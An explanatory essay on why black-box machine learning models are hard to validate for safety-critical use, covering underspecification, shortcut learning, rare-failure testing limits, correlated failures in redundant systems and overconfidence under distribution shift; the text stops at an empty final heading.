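# Black-box models in safety-critical uses: unknown assumptions, interpretability and the prediction of failure

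## What is the argument against black-box models in safety-critical uses?

A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Developers have used such models in medical imaging, driver assistance and avionics, where mistakes can injure people. Critics argue that if nobody knows which conditions a model relies on, nobody can predict where it will fail, so it should not make decisions on which lives depend. This argument combines several claims, some about how models behave and some about what engineers should tolerate, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

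### Terms

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, train brakes, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown of a reactor. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) covers a wider class of uses that also includes bail, parole and credit. The difference matters when an argument about one field uses evidence from the other.

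Engineers assess risk by combining how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and they consider a system safe when that risk falls below a level that society tolerates. To calculate this risk, they need to know how often each component will fail, which is hard to estimate without some idea of the conditions that make it fail.

A model is any rule that turns inputs into an estimate or a decision, such as a formula from physics, a hospital scoring sheet or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. In machine learning, a training algorithm rather than a person produces the rule, by adjusting the numbers, called parameters, until the model makes few errors on a set of examples. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the model's output to be reliable, whether or not anyone has stated it. The validity range is the set of conditions under which the model actually performs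 as required, so it is wider for a user who can tolerate errors of 5% than for one who cannot. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a hospital replaces its X-ray equipment. Developers usually check a model with a held-out test, which evaluates it on data they set aside from the same source as the training data.

A model can be a black box because it is complex or because it is secret, and the two problems call for different remedies. Rudin points out that when a complex model is open to inspection, people at least know its input variables and mathematical form. They may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret model. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors, yet its documentation suggests that people could understand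 the model if the company published it. Publishing a deep neural network would do little to make it understandable.

An interpretable model is built so that a person can see how each input affects the output. One of Rudin's examples, which also predicts arrest, consists of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account, produced after training, of why a black-box model gave an output. It is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. Rudin advises building an interpretable model in the first place.

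### A formula with a known limit

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, T = 2π√(L/g), assumes small swings. Here L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The true equation of motion is d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0, where θ is the angle from the vertical, but the derivation replaces sin θ with θ. The two are nearly equal for small angles in radians. For large angles, θ is bigger than sin θ, so the derivation overstates the pull back towards the centre and the formula gives too short a period.

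How much too short is something anyone can work out beforehand. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, start from the conservation of energy, which gives the speed of the bob at every angle, and add up the time over a quarter of a swing. For a pendulum released at angle θ₀ the exact period is

T = 4√(L/g) ∫₀^(π/2) dφ / √(1 − k² sin² φ), with k = sin(θ₀/2).

No elementary expression equals this integral, but it has a series, which Chachiyo (2025), in *Simple and accurate nonlinear pendulum motion for the full range of amplitudes*, gives as

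T = 2π√(L/g) × [1 + (1/2)²k² + (1·3/2·4)²k⁴ + …].

The textbook formula is the first term, and the remaining terms are its error. At 10 degrees, k is 0.087 and the error is about 0.2%. For larger swings, Kidd and Fogg tabulate the exact values in *A Simple Formula for the Large-Angle Pendulum Period*.

| Release angle | True period ÷ formula | Formula falls short of true period by |
|---|---|---|
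| 10° | 1.0019 | 0.2% |
| 30° | 1.0174 | 1.7% |
| 60° | 1.0732 | 6.8% |
| 90° | 1.1803 | 15.3% |
| 120° | 1.3729 | 27.2% |
| 150° | 1.7622 | 43.3% |

When a pendulum is released at 90 degrees, its true period is 18% longer than the small-angle formula predicts. As the release angle approaches 180 degrees, where the pendulum would balance upside down, the period grows without bound. An engineer can work out the formula's limits before building anything. Lima and Arun put the limit at 7 degrees for an error of 0.1% and at 16 degrees for 0.5%.

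Besides small swings, the theory assumes a cord that does not stretch and a bob that meets no air resistance. Kidd and Fogg's first apparatus, a drilled ball on a light thread, violated both of these conditions, and they replaced it with a metal bar weighing more than 12 pounds. Because the conditions are written down, someone who gets a bad measurement has only a few likely causes to check.

Now suppose someone who does not know the theory measures the period of several hundred swings, all under 30 degrees, and fits a curve to the results. Many curves will fit, including a parabola that Bernoulli derived in 1749, Kidd and Fogg's approximation and the exact solution. At 30 degrees these three give periods of 1.0171, 1.0175 and 1.0174 times the textbook value, and the differences are smaller than the 0.1% error of a typical stopwatch measurement. At 150 degrees they give 1.43, 1.97 and 1.76.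 Timings under 30 degrees cannot show which curve to trust at larger angles, and holding back some of those timings as a test does not help, because all three curves pass. A fitted curve also gives a period for 150 degrees without any indication that the data stopped at 30.

### The argument in steps

The case against black boxes generalises from the fitted curve. Written out, it runs as follows.

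1. Every model rests on assumptions.
2. People cannot read from a black box which assumptions it rests on.
3. Held-out tests do not reveal them.
4. When an assumption fails, performance can collapse without warning.
5. So nobody can predict the point of failure, and the model should not carry safety-critical decisions.

According to the National Academies committee, a conventional component has a written specification of what it must do, while a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. Relying on a learned component therefore means assuming that those examples vary in every important way that future inputs will, which the committee says developers cannot check before deployment.

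The critics agree on the second step, though they have different models in mind. The committee writes of large neural networks, whose internals nobody can yet inspect for gaps in what the training data covered. Safety engineers in the German car and rail industries make a similar complaint. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers normally assess a system by examining its structure, which they cannot do for a network with up to trillions of interacting parameters. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a model kept secret. Its score takes no account of how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to add that themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know this, and a published model would have let every judge see the assumption. Rich Caruana offers an alternative to the black box. In 2015 he and colleagues applied generalised additive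 models to healthcare, in work that Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) cite in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each input, and a doctor can look at the curves one by one.

An experiment on a pendulum bears on both the third and fourth steps. In *Extrapolation and learning equations*, Martius and Lampert (2016) trained several kinds of model to predict a pendulum's motion from its angle and angular velocity. They drew 1,000 training points from a limited range, then tested the models inside that range and in regions one and a half times and twice its size. Inside the range, an ordinary neural network had an average error of 0.014, close to the noise in the data, and a network designed to learn equations had an error of 0.010. A buyer might have chosen either based on these figures. In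 the widest region, the ordinary network's error rose to 0.364, on outputs that never exceed 1 in size, while the equation learner's was 0.016. Martius and Lampert observe that testing on held-out data measures how well a model predicts between its training examples, whereas they wanted to know how it performs beyond them.

There is separate support for the claim in the fourth step that failure comes "without warning". According to the National Academies committee, it is difficult to determine with existing methods whether training data covers a new input well. An image consists of so many numbers that every image is far from every other, so even the meaning of "coverage" is unclear. When there is no reliable way to recognise an unfamiliar input, a wrong answer looks the same as a right one.

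The critics disagree about the fifth step. Rudin considers a rule that would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and a milder rule that would make organisations report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Either rule would allow a black box that outperformed every interpretable model, although Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed one. The committee recommends building systems that tolerate a fallible component, rather than a ban. For instance, designers could add radar and lidar (ranging by laser) to detect objects that a camera-based model misses. The committee compares the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that designers commonly demand of safety-critical systems, and concludes that machine learning alone cannot meet that standard.

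The argument is missing a premise. Engineers use many parts whose individual failures they cannot predict, and they manage the risk by duplicating the parts and knowing roughly how often they fail. Being unable to predict a model's point of failure is therefore not enough reason to keep it from making the decision. It must also be true that no surrounding safeguard would catch the failure in time, or that nobody can estimate even the failure rate. Either may be true of a given system, but neither follows from the first four steps.

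### What the argument takes for granted

Nolte and colleagues think opacity accounts for less of the problem than most statements of the argument suggest. They grant that black-box models bring risks of their own, but they trace much of the uncertainty in automated driving to the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation however they build the system. In their example, a car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The developers had never specified that hidden areas can contain people, and a program written line by line would have the same gap.

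Claes and colleagues provide counter-evidence that a neural network can be made valid over a wider range without replacing it with another kind of model. They trained networks to predict the strength of concrete, using only samples up to 15 days old, and tested them on older ones. Ordinary networks failed to reproduce the true relationship, in which strength rises with the logarithm of age. The researchers then trained networks under a constraint that held the average effect of age to a logarithmic curve at points spread over the whole range of ages. These networks did nearly as well on old concrete as networks trained on samples of all ages. Applying the constraint only at the ages in the training data helped much less, and with few samples it made the predictions worse. The improvement came from existing knowledge about old concrete that was missing from the training data.

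The word "collapse" can also mean either that a failure is sudden or that it comes without warning. The pendulum formula's error is neither, since it grows smoothly and anyone can calculate it. The errors of Martius and Lampert's ordinary network rose from 0.014 to 0.150 to 0.364 as the test region widened. That looks more gradual than sudden, although averages over whole regions could hide a sudden jump. A gradual rise in error is still dangerous if no one is measuring it, but it leaves room for safety margins that a sudden jump would not.

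An interpretable model can still depend on assumptions that its users can't see. The formula for a pendulum's period, T = 2π√(L/g), is easy to read, but it is accurate only for small swings, and the angle of the swing doesn't appear in it. People know this limit from the derivation and the fuller theory behind the formula. Someone who had only the formula could understand every symbol and still misjudge the period of a pendulum released at 90 degrees.

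Martius and Lampert's equation learner builds readable equations from sines, cosines, products and a few other pieces. It recovered the correct law for a simple pendulum. They then applied it to a pendulum hanging from a moving cart, whose equations involve division, an operation they had left out. Within the training range, the equation learner and an ordinary neural network both had errors of about 0.010. Just beyond that range, the equation learner's error was 0.062 and the ordinary network's was 0.018, and further out both did badly.

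## Why can a model pass its tests and still rest on an unknown assumption?

No test inside the training range could have distinguished Martius and Lampert's two models of a pendulum on a cart. A held-out test uses data from the same source as the training data, so a good score doesn't show how the model will behave on other data. Any test is also finite, so it provides little evidence about failures as rare as those that aircraft designers must rule out.

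### What a held-out score measures

Training picks one model, f, out of a large family, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's parameters. To compare the candidates, developers need a measure of error. Let P stand for the source of the training data, x for an input and y for the right answer. A loss function, ℓ, assigns a penalty to each prediction, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The predictive risk of a model is its average penalty over everything the source could produce:

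R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Developers can't calculate this average exactly, so they estimate it with a held-out test. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the estimate is the error rate on that test. The estimate applies to future inputs only if they also come from P.

Underspecification means that training can return many models that score equally well on held-out tests but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use F* for the set of near-optimal predictors, the models whose risk is close to the lowest that training can reach. There may be many of them. A held-out test can rule out models outside F*, but it cannot choose between those inside it, because they all score about the same. Their error rates may be far apart on data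 from another source.

Chance partly determines which member of F* a developer gets. Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a developer can easily get another member by training again with a new seed.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, quantify this problem. Roughly, they measure the share of a model family made up by the largest group of models that all fit the training and validation data yet disagree on data from elsewhere. They conclude that a score on familiar data cannot identify the model that will work on unfamiliar data without an added assumption. For instance, if every bird in a set of photographs appears against a natural background, a person has to specify whether the label refers to the bird or the background, because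 the photographs do not show which.

### A simulated epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues begin with a model that has only two unknown numbers. It divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N, dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D, dR/dt = I/D.

Here β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. The researchers generated an epidemic from these same equations, so the form of the model was correct. They only had to recover β and D from the early infection counts.

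Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine the difference between β and 1/D but not the value of either. The table below gives four pairs of values that all produce growth of 0.1 a day, which doubles the number of infections about once a week. The last column shows the peak share of people infected at the same time, which the equations give as 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD.

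| Infectious period, D (days) | Transmission rate, β (per day) | Early growth rate (per day) | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 30% |

All four pairs would pass a held-out test, as would the curves fitted to small swings of a pendulum. In the experiment, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the fitting procedure started, and equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside knowledge, since they can estimate D from studies of patients and β from data on how often people meet.

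The epidemic model's three equations are easy to read, and a line of algebra shows what the early data leave undetermined, so a forecaster knows what to measure. Nobody can do the same algebra for a black-box network with millions of parameters, so developers have to look for underspecification by experiment.

### Identical training, different models

D'Amour and colleagues train the same model several times, changing only the seed or some other minor detail. They check that the copies score about equally on the held-out test, then compare them on stress tests, each designed to show whether one stated expectation about the model's behaviour is false. If the copies differ much more on a stress test than on the held-out test, the training procedure has left that behaviour to chance.

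The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the held-out test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A much larger model, first trained on a far bigger collection of images, was more accurate on both. Its accuracy still varied more across copies when the pictures had reduced contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

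One of the medical models detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs of the eye. Its developers took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on eye photographs from the United States and India. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for this further training, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some of this could be due to sample size, since the new camera supplied only 287 examples against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical comparison that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007. They also compared how closely two of the copies' predicted probabilities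 matched the actual frequency of disease. The two copies were almost identical in this respect on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. A clinic using the new camera could not have known from the standard test which copy it had.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small samples would produce, and only one of the four types they examined varied notably more than that (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests could easily be luck, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

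Their health-record experiment shows what kind of assumption can go unnoticed. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition by measuring creatinine in the blood, and most patients have this test as part of a routine morning panel. Patients who need closer watching may have extra tests at other hours. The time of a test can therefore help predict kidney injury, but that link depends on the hospital's routine and could disappear if the routine changed.

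D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of this model, using five seeds for each of three network designs. Their held-out scores lay between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that rewards finding cases without raising false alarms. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day in the test data, and in a further test they also removed the blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread out, most of all with both changes together. The changes reversed far more decisions in one version than in another that differed only in its seed, and the reversed decisions were mostly for different patients or at different times.

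Some of the fall in accuracy may have been legitimate, since the removed blood tests also carry medical information. That does not explain why two identically trained copies reacted so differently. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without any record of the time did just as well on the held-out test. The dependence on the clock was therefore unnecessary, and removing it would not have lowered the score developers use to choose models.

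Underspecification also affects models much simpler than neural networks. The same researchers built 1,000 linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so any variant in such a group can stand in for the others. Models that used different stand-ins were about equally accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Among participants classed as non-British, accuracy varied much more widely, and a model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135). Anyone could have read these models' weights, but doing so would not have shown which variants cause high pressure and which merely accompany the cause.

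### Shortcuts that improve the score

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about how they looked.

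At least three rules would have passed the original test. A model could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into nested groups. Some possible rules fit the training data, some of those also pass a held-out test, and only some of those still work when conditions change. A held-out test catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

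In the star example, a model that used shape would have scored just as well as one that used position. In other cases, a model can get the best score only by using the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so a model that used the ink could make better predictions than any model that used only the skin. It would lose this advantage in a clinic that ran it on photographs taken before a doctor had marked anything.

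If the training data leave the choice open, a developer can add a requirement, such as ignoring the time of day, without lowering the held-out score. If the best score depends on the shortcut, as with the ink, the developer has to collect different data or accept a lower score. Retraining the model several times can help to distinguish the two cases. If the copies all fail in the same way, the data or the network's design probably pushes them towards the shortcut, but if they fail in different ways, the data leave the choice open.

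Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the copies may rely on the same shortcut. A network of the kind Geirhos and colleagues used tends to learn position even though shape would work as well, and retraining it with new seeds might never produce a model that used shape. A convolutional network could not have used that shortcut, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image. Teney and colleagues also found that different starting values do not always produce clearly different models, so they added a penalty that forces the copies to use different features. On a task of answering questions about pictures, their three models gave the same answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the image. D'Amour and colleagues accept that their method, which mostly varies the seed, underestimates the problem.

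### What newer studies add

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a speech recognition study from September 2026, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy found a larger effect than any of the medical experiments did. They fine-tuned one model six times on the same 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, changing only the seed. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words that the six copies got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points. The copy with the best score on the audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. All six started from identical parameter values, so most of the difference probably came from the order of the training examples.

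The seed also changed the copies' error rates for different groups. In another dataset, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, and that rate varied by 4.68 points across the six copies. A researcher who trained the model only once would have reported an uncertainty of 1.76 points, because the usual calculation accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training.

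More varied training data reduced the problem. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with the effect of deliberately changing how much the model compressed the audio. With 460 hours of training data, the seed mattered more in 23 of 30 comparisons. When they added 500 hours of less clean recordings, the seed mattered more in only 6. The amount of data alone does not seem to explain this, since increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours had increased the variation. The study covers one family of models, in English only, and six seeds give a rough estimate of the spread.

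Other researchers have begun to build seed variation into their methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show how this variation raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) tries the remedy of adding outside knowledge by using clinicians' experience to constrain a prostate cancer model.

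### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose that developers solved all of this and could test a model under exactly the conditions of its future use. They would still have to run the test for long enough. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, an engineer wants to know how high λ could plausibly be. The usual answer is the rate at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

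e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if there are no failures in n hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. The rule also applies to patients or images, provided that each trial is independent and has the same chance of failure. A hospital could test a diagnostic model on 3,000 representative cases. If the model made no serious mistakes, its failure rate would be below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

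Civil aircraft designers commonly work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

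Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the limit is not unreasonable for a large fleet. At that rate, a given system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, reached the same conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Faster testing helps some systems. One that makes a single decision a day, which takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.3 years. But a flight-control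 computer that already handles ten inputs a second gains nothing at that testing speed. Engineers could instead run billions of hours in simulation, but the result would hold only for the conditions the simulator reproduces. They would still not know whether those conditions match real flight, and a held-out test leaves the same question open.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule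 that out only with another long run of testing. This is a particular problem for neural networks because retraining can alter every parameter. As the seed experiments show, the new version may score the same as the old one but behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, so test hours on the old version are poor evidence about the new one.

The error rates of image classifiers are much too high for this kind of testing to be the main obstacle. The National Academies committee compared 97% accuracy on ImageNet with a target of 10⁻⁹, and even that comparison makes the classifier look too accurate. The 97% comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), where it is the share of pictures for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The first guess was right for 84.3%. Later models do better, including the larger one that D'Amour and colleagues tested, which averaged 86.2%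 on its first guess.

The two numbers also have different units. The classifier's error rate is per picture, while aircraft designers count catastrophes per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any single mistake could cause a crash, the classifier could make no more than one mistake in 36 trillion pictures. In practice most mistakes are harmless, and a car that misses a pedestrian in one picture may detect the same person in the next. The comparison therefore shows that the gap is enormous, but not its exact size. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a more basic difference that Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, described at a webinar. Machine learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

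### When redundancy helps

A system can be much safer than its parts. Butler and Finelli describe a system in which three versions of a program vote on each output, so the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails on a given run with probability p, and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in a million, this is about 3 in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, yet engineers would only need to test each version enough to show that it fails no more than about once in a million runs.

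Redundancy could in principle close even the gap in reliability between a classifier and an aircraft. Suppose a vehicle has six detectors that each miss 3% of obstacles, and it brakes if any of them reports one. If the misses were independent, all six would miss fewer than one obstacle in a billion (0.03⁶ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The vehicle would also brake for every false alarm, which limits how far designers can take this approach.

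These calculations depend on the programs failing independently. If they don't, the probability that Butler and Finelli's three programs fail within an hour could be as high as 1%, about a million times the calculated figure. Butler and Finelli accept that independence is a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns when the duplicate parts have separate housings and power supplies. The assumption is harder to justify for design errors, because people who solve the same problem may make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli describe a test of this by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

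Neural networks trained on the same data also tend to fail on the same inputs. D'Amour and colleagues' figures for 50 copies of ResNet-50 show this. Each copy mislabels about 24% of the held-out pictures, so if the mistakes were independent, two copies would both be wrong on about 6%. But any two copies give different labels for only 16% of the pictures, so each can be wrong while the other is right on at most about 8%. Both are therefore wrong on at least 16%, nearly three times as many as independence predicts. For the larger and more accurate model, the same calculation gives a factor of more than five. Some of the shared mistakes may come from pictures that are hard to recognise or have the wrong label, but a vote between copies would not correct those either.

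Retraining a model with a new seed therefore gives only limited protection. The copies may make different mistakes where the training data leave the behaviour open, but a new seed does little about a shortcut that improves the score, because training favours that shortcut in every copy. Ten skin-cancer models that had learned to rely on the same ink marks could all go wrong on the same unmarked photograph.

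Different kinds of sensor, such as the radar and lidar that the committee recommends, share fewer causes of error than copies of one network, but they may still share some. Heavy fog can affect both a camera and a lidar, and two detectors may both have learned from data in which nobody crossed the road with a wheelchair. Engineers can look for such common causes, but testing cannot show that none remain. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would calculate that joint failures were a thousand times rarer than they really were.

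Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, propose a two-channel design that does not require measuring how far the channels' failures depend on each other. However, one channel must have a very low failure rate, so a network that makes mistakes in several cases out of a hundred could not be that channel.

Ordinary software faces the same statistical limit. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the 10⁻⁹ requirement for civil aircraft did not cover software faults, and developers of the most critical software did not usually show that it met a numerical target. They relied partly on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini doubted was enough, even combined with testing. But engineers can at least read a conventional program and check it against a written specification. With a black-box model they lose much of that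 evidence, and testing cannot make up for it when the failures that matter are this rare.

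## Is failure outside the validity range sudden, and can it be predicted?

When an assumption fails, a black-box model's performance can collapse without warning, as critics of these models argue, but it can also decline gradually, and researchers have predicted some failures from outside the model. A drop can also be sudden because the input data changed suddenly. If a hospital replaces its scanners overnight, a model's accuracy can drop from one day to the next, even if it would have declined smoothly had the images changed little by little.

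### How a small change can cause a large failure

Some systems behave differently on either side of a threshold. A pendulum on a rigid rod normally swings up, stops and comes back. If its speed at the lowest point exceeds 2√(gL), it passes over the top and keeps going round. For a rod one metre long, this limit is 6.26 metres per second. At 6.2 metres per second the pendulum rises to about 164 degrees and swings back, but at 6.3 it goes over the top. The energy equation gives this threshold in advance, but a curve fitted to slower swings would predict a return even above the threshold.

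Engineers also build thresholds into the systems around a model. Suppose a car brakes whenever its model puts the probability of an obstacle at 50% or more. As fog thickens, the probability for the same obstacle might fall from 52% to 49%, and the car would stop braking for it. Engineers could see this decline only if they recorded the probabilities as well as the braking decisions.

Even when there is no obvious threshold, a small change in conditions can make a model perform much worse. The National Academies committee describes racing drones, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones. One altered track isn't enough to tell whether the drones got worse gradually or all at once.

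A classifier's output can also give no sign that an input is unlike the training data. Classifiers usually report a confidence, the probability they assign to their chosen answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU network, a common type of network, can approach 100% on inputs that are nothing like the training data. The units in a ReLU network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class changes linearly with the input.

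Now take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α. The network converts its scores f₁, f₂, … into a confidence in class k with the formula

confidence = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + …).

With two classes whose scores differ by d, the model's confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73% for a gap of 1, 95% for a gap of 3 and more than 99.99% for a gap of 10. The theorem holds for almost every direction of x, under the mild condition that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region. Dividing all the scores by a constant afterwards, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help because the gap still grows without limit.

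The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness has a limit. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cars and birds. Its average confidence was 95% on held-out CIFAR-10 pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers and about 83% on random noise. A classifier that spread its confidence evenly across the ten classes would report 10%. The researchers then trained a version to give low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar pictures with different labels, its confidence stayed at 76%.

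Feedback can turn a small error into a large one. AI weather models typically forecast six hours ahead, then use the result as the input for the next six hours. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe a Google DeepMind model that reaches 15 days in this way, which takes 60 steps. If each step multiplies an error e₀ by a factor a, then after n steps the error is

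eₙ = e₀aⁿ.

If each step multiplies the error by 1.1, the error grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps and about 300-fold in 60. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks to an eighth of its size in 20 steps. Testing one step at a time could easily miss this difference. Real forecast errors do not grow by a fixed factor, and some growth is realistic because the atmosphere itself magnifies small disturbances. But in a hurricane experiment described in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that a few forecasts became unstable and eventually blew up. They had already added random noise to the training inputs, which they found essential for keeping forecasts stable.

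### A scanner tag that stops working

A shortcut can fail even when every input looks normal. A hospital might send most patients with a certain disease to one scanner and most other patients to another, and each scanner might print its own small tag in the corner of the image. A classifier trained there learns to diagnose from the tag, which matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases, so its held-out accuracy is 95%. A second hospital uses the same two kinds of scanner but assigns patients to them at random. There the tag matches the diagnosis in only 50% of cases, so the classifier does no better than chance.

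If a share q of all patients comes from the second hospital, the overall accuracy is

0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.95 − 0.45q.

| Share of patients from the new hospital | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 5% | 92.75% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 50% |

The new hospital sees the failure on its first day. A company that adds the hospital's patients gradually and monitors only the model's overall performance sees a slow decline, which it might attribute to harder cases.

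Averaging accuracy across hospitals also makes the failure harder to detect. Among the first 20 patients at the new hospital, the classifier would make about 10 mistakes, compared with an expected one at its old error rate. If that rate still held, the chance of 10 or more mistakes would be about one in 100 million. If those 20 patients are pooled with 380 from the first hospital, the expected number of mistakes rises from 20 to 29, and at the old error rate 29 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for each hospital would expose the failure much sooner, provided that someone thinks to divide the results this way and the correct diagnoses arrive promptly.

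### Predicting accuracy in a new setting

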